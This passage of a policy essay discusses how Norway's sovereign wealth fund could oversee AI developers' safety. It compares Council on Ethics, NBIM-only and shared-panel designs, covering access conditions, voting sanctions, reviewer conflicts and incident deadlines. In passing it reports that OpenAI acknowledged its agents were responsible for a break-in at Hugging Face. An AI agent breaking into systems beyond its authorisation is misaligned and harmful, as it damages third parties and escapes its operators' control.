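A criterion on inadequate safeguards would avoid part of the Caterpillar dispute, because the Council would judge the developer's own behavior and would not have to show how closely the company was linked to a foreign army. But it would not resolve the difficulty of excluding very large companies. Even if the case against Alphabet were perfectly documented, the bank should normally engage with the company before considering exclusion, and it might be allowed to give priority to financial returns.

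Secrecy would add to this under the committee's proposal. A company that the bank would never exclude could stay in dialogue indefinitely, and the Council's criticism of it would then probably never be published. The largest developers would therefore avoid both the public criticism and the sale of their shares that a small excluded company would face.

If Alphabet knew that the assessment would stay confidential, it might show the Council test results or accident records that it would never publish. The Council could then reach a better judgement than it could from public documents, without starting a diplomatic quarrel. But only Norges Bank would know the judgement, so nobody outside could check whether the bank had acted on it.

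## What would a fund's AI safety body need to look like?

Norway could restore the Council as it worked before November 2025, adopt the Gjedrem committee's version, or leave the scrutiny of AI developers to NBIM. It could also set up a technical panel with other public funds. The table compares these designs on the four functions of an oversight body and on how independent each would be of the owner's financial and political interests.

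| | Council before November 2025 | Committee's proposal | NBIM alone | Shared technical panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The ministry's criteria, which lack one for AI | The same, with more leniency for generic products | NBIM's 2023 statement, which sets no minimum | Detailed, if the funds can agree on it |
| Information | Public sources and what companies volunteer | Perhaps more, because companies could speak in confidence | Regular talks with boards, but little technical evidence | The best, if developers let the panel in |
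| Judgement | Independent, without AI expertise | Independent, without AI expertise | By the manager of the investment | Expert, but only advisory |
| Consequences | Public exclusion or observation | The bank chooses, normally starting with dialogue | Votes, dialogue and unannounced sales | None of its own |
| Freedom from financial interests | Strong | Strong in the assessment, weak in the choice of measure | Weak | Strong, if funds with private stakes in developers stay out |
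| Freedom from political interests | Good, until parliament stepped in | Weaker, because foreign reactions may count | Fair | Better, because no single parliament can close it |

### Choosing between the designs

Tollersrud calls the old Council a kind of gold standard that many countries have copied. Its main weaknesses for overseeing AI were that it had no specialists and few options between doing nothing and recommending a public measure.

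The committee's version would fix part of the second problem but create others. *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* (Schjerva, 2026) describes two new considerations for Norges Bank before it excludes a company. The first is whether the fund could remain broad, global and diversified without that company. The second is how the company's home country might react, since in the worst case the fund could lose access to a market. The committee set no company size at which the first consideration begins to matter. Schjerva, who works for the consultancy Rud Pedersen, calls the result "too big to exclude".

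He also reports that selling a generic product would not normally be grounds for exclusion, even if a customer used it for gross violations. This could protect a developer whose general-purpose model helped a criminal gang. The draft criterion would protect the developer less because it concerns the developer's own safeguards.

In 2014 Norway's governing coalition of the Conservatives and the Progress Party proposed disbanding the Council and moving its work into NBIM. Norway's News in English reported that every member of parliament's finance committee, including those from the governing parties, wanted to keep the Council.

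The idea has some merit because the people who assess a developer would also talk to it, which is the main advantage of the Swedish model. NBIM is also ahead of most investors on AI. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), by Majority Action, an American group that presses investors to use their votes, names NBIM among the leaders and finds that none of the 25 largest American asset managers mention AI in their voting policies. But that is a low standard, and NBIM's managers would be judging companies whose profits count towards their own results.

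No public funds yet share a technical panel on AI. The closest equivalent is a coalition on ethical AI led by Amundi, Fidelity International and two other asset managers. Since 2022 it has asked the largest technology companies to publish ethical principles, show how they apply them, oversee AI properly and assess its effects on human rights. These requests are sensible, but the coalition does not examine how well a developer protects its model weights.

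A panel that could do this need not cost much. Twelve specialists at 3 million kroner each, including overheads, would cost 36 million kroner a year, or 7.2 million per fund if five funds split the cost. The total is almost twice the Council's budget, but less than half a percent of what Norway spends on running the fund. Working 45 weeks a year, the specialists would have 540 person-weeks, enough for 20 studies the size of METR's at Anthropic. The panel might have trouble hiring top researchers, who earn far more at AI companies.

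The funds would also have to choose their partners carefully. The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to want a favorable verdict. In the United States, investors who agree to act together and jointly own more than 5 percent of a company have to register as a group. The panel should therefore share its findings and let each fund decide how to vote.

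The best arrangement would probably combine the designs. A shared panel would establish the facts, the Council would judge them against Norway's criterion, and Norges Bank would act and explain its decisions. This arrangement has more steps than any single design, so it could easily become slow. It would also need several parts that none of the existing institutions has.

### Access as a condition of support

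Tangen and Smith Ihenacho already want AI companies to give trusted outsiders the information they need to verify a system. NBIM could require this by refusing to vote for a developer's directors, or buy shares in its new offerings, unless the developer let the panel see its safety tests, incident records and controls on models that only its staff use.

A developer that cooperated with the panel would have to spend staff time and risk a leak, but it could answer one panel's questions instead of separate questionnaires from thirty investors.

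If NBIM learned of a serious accident before the public did, securities law could also forbid it to trade the company's shares until the news came out. The panel should therefore keep the evidence it reviews to itself. Even its conclusion might move the share price, so NBIM should normally receive it at the same time as the public.

Requiring developers to give the panel access would work best before a company lists its shares. It would work much less well at Alphabet, whose founders do not need Norway's votes. A developer might also agree to give access but show the panel only records that make the company look good. The panel would therefore have to choose some of the records itself, and say publicly when a company did not allow this.

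### A consequence for refusing

A condition needs a consequence that the company knows about in advance. NBIM set one for climate change in its report on responsible investment for 2022, when it announced that it would vote against directors after "material failures in the oversight, management or disclosure of climate risk", as quoted in OE Digital's *Norway' $1.35 Trillion Wealth Fund to Vote Against Board Members*.

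A few pension funds have adopted similar policies for AI. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, will consider voting against the responsible director if a company has governed AI badly and there is evidence of "egregious social impact". San Francisco's fund for city employees acts only after poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders. According to Majority Action, that fund and Vermont's were the first American public pension funds to include boards' responsibility for AI in their voting policies.

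These rules would do little against a developer that hides its safety tests, because they apply only after something has gone wrong. The climate rule is a better model because it covers poor disclosure. An AI version could state that if a developer refuses access without a good reason, NBIM will vote against the director who chairs the committee responsible for risk.

NBIM would lose some goodwill by doing this, and the director would almost certainly keep the seat. But directors of large American companies often get more than 95 percent of the vote, so if five funds with 1.2 percent each voted no, support might fall below 90 percent, and other shareholders would ask why. The rule would do more harm than good if NBIM announced it and then made an exception for Microsoft. NBIM could also wait up to a year for an answer about a dangerous model, because annual meetings are a year apart.

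### Outside reviewers

NBIM already takes outside advice on climate change. Its Climate Advisory Board consists of its chief governance and compliance officer and four external advisers: a Harvard law professor, the head of a conservation organisation, a partner in a consultancy and an executive from the oil industry.

According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Climate Advisory Board*, the board's members may advise on how NBIM manages climate risk, how it should vote and talk to companies, and what it should tell regulators. They also assess NBIM's own climate work against its governing documents and best international practice. This last task is valuable because NBIM otherwise mostly evaluates itself.

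Their listed tasks do not include investigating companies, publishing findings or making decisions. An AI board set up the same way could tell NBIM that its questions to Alphabet were too vague, but could not find out whether Alphabet's answers were true.

The climate advisers also have a clear goal. Norges Bank Investment Management's (NBIM's) *2030 Climate action plan* explains that the ministry's mandate bases responsible investment on the long-term aim that companies become compatible with net zero emissions. No such aim exists for AI, so the ministry would have to write one. Otherwise, AI advisers could judge NBIM only against their own opinions.

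The advisers' jobs show why the panel would need rules on conflicts of interest. The law professor, Jody Freeman, is an independent director of the American oil company ConocoPhillips. Bjørn Otto Sverdrup works for Equinor, the Norwegian oil company, and chairs the executive committee of an industry initiative on climate. People like these know how oil companies make decisions, which may justify the conflict when they give general advice. But someone paid by Google should not help judge whether the safeguards at Google or its rivals are adequate.

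A reasonable rule would bar reviewers who hold shares in a developer, take money from one or have worked for one in the past two years. Reviewers would also have to report any talks about a job, as happened on METR's team at Anthropic. But the rule would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. If it left only academics who had never seen a large training run, the panel would be independent but easy to fool. The panel might do better to accept some former employees and keep them off cases about their old company.

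### Deadlines in weeks

For a serious incident, the body could write to the developer within three days, expect a reply within two weeks and reach a provisional view within six weeks. A full assessment could follow after three months. By comparison, the Council took 11 to 12 months from its first letter to a recommendation on KDDI.

This timetable would have been tight but possible after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July 2026 that its agents were responsible, so the provisional view would have been due on 1 September. By then METR had published its investigation, which the panel could have relied on. The panel could also have asked Microsoft, through which the fund has its stake in OpenAI, what it was doing about OpenAI's testing.

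Responding quickly requires people on call, even in months when nothing happens. The Council would also have to change its meeting routine. The Council on Ethics reports that it held 15 meetings in 2025, up from 10 in each of the two previous years. That is about one every three and a half weeks, so a six-week deadline allows only one or two.

The greater danger is that the early view is wrong. A company needs time to correct errors, and a mistaken provisional finding may do lasting harm to its reputation. The body should therefore limit the early view to what has happened and what remains unknown, and leave any judgement about unacceptable risk to the full assessment. The short deadlines should also apply only to serious incidents. The body can handle a slow decline in a company's safety spending as an ordinary case.

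### Measures short of exclusion

Because the fund would pay a high price for excluding a large developer and the developer would barely feel it, most of the useful measures are smaller ones. They could follow one another like this:

| Measure | When the bank would use it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Private letter with specific requests | The panel has found a gap that the developer can fix | The developer keeps promising to fix it |
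| Public statement of concern | Three months have passed without a good answer | The company's lawyers take over, and it stops talking |
| Shareholder proposal, or a vote against a director | The company has still not acted by the next annual meeting | Founders control the votes |
| Refusal to buy new shares | The developer needs money while the problem remains | Other investors buy them |
| Observation for one year | The outcome is uncertain | The safeguards change faster than the reports on them |
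| Exclusion | Everything else has failed and the risk is unacceptable | The company loses little, and the fund gives up its votes |

The bank should be able to skip steps in serious cases. Each step also needs a time limit, since open-ended dialogue has no consequences for a company. Amnesty International's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* warns that under the Gjedrem committee's proposals, some companies could stay in the fund despite serious human rights risks, even after dialogue had failed. John Peder Egenæs, who leads Amnesty in Norway, fears that some investments would become too important to exclude.

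With time limits, the bank could still decide to keep a company, but it would have to do so openly and on a known date. The bank might never take the last step against Alphabet. The earlier steps would then have to work without it, and a few could. For example, a developer about to sell shares may well care about a public statement that it has refused to show its accident records.

### Reasons in public

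For AI, a fund would lose more than it gained from the secrecy of the interim guidelines, because publication is one of the few steps a small shareholder can take that a founder with most of the votes cannot block.

The body would have good reasons to keep some things secret. A detailed account of how to steal a model's weights would help thieves, and companies will show less to people who publish everything. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they disclose it. The body could do the same, and withhold technical details for longer. It could also list what it had seen but could not discuss, as METR does.

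The developer should be able to ask for deletions from the published version but not to decide on them alone. Otherwise that version might lose the evidence that supported the conclusion, as happened with METR's study of Anthropic. The main drawback of this rule is that some developers would refuse to give the panel access.

Norges Bank would have to publish its reasons as well, including when it keeps shares in a company after the Council has found an unacceptable risk. If the bank kept the shares because of the size of the holding or because it feared American retaliation, it should say so. The bank could easily meet this rule with standard paragraphs like those beside NBIM's votes, so it should have to answer the Council's main points one by one.

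### What public AI bodies can do

Several governments already have specialists who examine AI models. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. An investor's powers seem modest compared with those of the EU's AI Office, but less so compared with those of the other two.

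| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | A fund's AI safety body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | No | No | No, but the fund can withhold support |
| Test models before release | Can demand access for evaluations, but developers need no approval to release | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| Fine a developer | Yes, through the Commission: up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | No | No | No |
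| Block a model | The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU | No | No | No |

Alphabet's revenue is about 400 billion dollars a year, so the largest possible EU fine would be around 12 billion. Selling all the fund's Alphabet shares would barely raise the company's cost of capital, so the fund can't put as much financial pressure on Alphabet as the EU can, however it arranges its committees in Oslo.

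The British and American institutes have no such legal powers, but unlike an investor, they can work with intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories. This lets them test whether a model contains information about biological or nuclear weapons that nobody may publish. A panel hired by pension funds should ask the developer whether an institute has tested the model, what it found and what the company did about it, rather than try to repeat the tests.

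A shareholder can ask a company about models that regulation may not cover. The EU's rules, for example, mainly concern models that developers offer on the European market, so they may not apply to a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California. A shareholder can also ask whether the chief executive's bonus rewards a safe launch or just an early one, what Microsoft demands of OpenAI, and why a company reported 80 incidents to a regulator but only 27 to the public. It can put the same questions to a developer in a country with no AI law.

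As part-owner of nearly every listed company, the fund also has more reason than most shareholders to ask questions. But it cannot search an office, protect a whistleblower or stop a release at short notice. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho seem to recognise the limits of investors' power, since they note in their statement that many experts and companies favour an international oversight body for AI.

### Is this foreign policy by other means?

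Nearly all the relevant developers are American or Chinese. If an institution owned by the Norwegian state declared one of them reckless, the company's government might reasonably see it as an act of the Norwegian state. The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) warns that this perception could trigger reactions, and the American protest over Caterpillar makes the warning credible.

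Supporters of such a body can reply that an owner is entitled to ask how its own company manages a danger, as private shareholders routinely do. The Council could also measure American developers against the promises in their own safety frameworks and against California's law, rather than against a Norwegian standard. If several countries' funds backed the panel, its findings would look less like a message from the Norwegian government, although the US government might see the funds as a hostile bloc.

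The body would have to be even-handed to be convincing. The fund also owns shares in Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Tencent. If the body examined only the companies that let it in, it would probably criticise American companies most, so refusing access should have the same consequences for Tencent as for Meta.

Schjerva adds that letting threats of tariffs or visa restrictions influence whether the fund excludes a company is political too. Norway would be showing that such threats work even if they are never carried out. Companies from powerful countries would get protection that companies from small countries lack. Norges Bank would also have to learn to predict American domestic politics, an odd task for an institution that is supposed to stay out of politics.

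He is right that no choice here is free of politics, but some are riskier than others, and a finance minister has to consider how much a quarrel could cost a fund that holds 2.3 trillion dollars of savings. The sensible compromise is for the Council to leave politics out of its assessment and for the bank to consider it only when choosing a measure. The public could then see whether the bank chose a mild measure because the safety case was weak or because the company's government was powerful.

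### Could the fund's approval reassure people too much?

If the fund examined a developer and kept its shares, the developer could tell customers and lawmakers that the world's largest sovereign wealth fund had found nothing wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a dangerous gap in their safeguards, and the panel finds half of these gaps and raises no false alarms. It would pass 90 developers, 10 of which have a gap. A developer that passes would therefore have an 11 percent chance of a dangerous gap, compared with 20 percent before the review.

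That is a real improvement, but still far from safe. If politicians treated the 11 percent as zero and dropped a planned law, the review would have done more harm than good. The risk is highest when a company has prepared well for the examination, because the panel will then miss more than half.

The body could publish what it had examined, what the company had withheld and which problems it had found, without certifying the developer or commenting on whether it was safe. Each report should cover a stated period and lapse after a year, or sooner if the company changed its safeguards substantially. Owning shares in a developer need not imply approval either, since few people see the fund's stakes in about 7,100 companies as an endorsement of them all.

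This would help, though companies would still quote the most favorable sentence. Keeping the Council's assessments confidential would make the problem worse. The fund would own shares both in developers the Council had found careful and in developers it had privately judged dangerous, and outsiders could not tell which were which.
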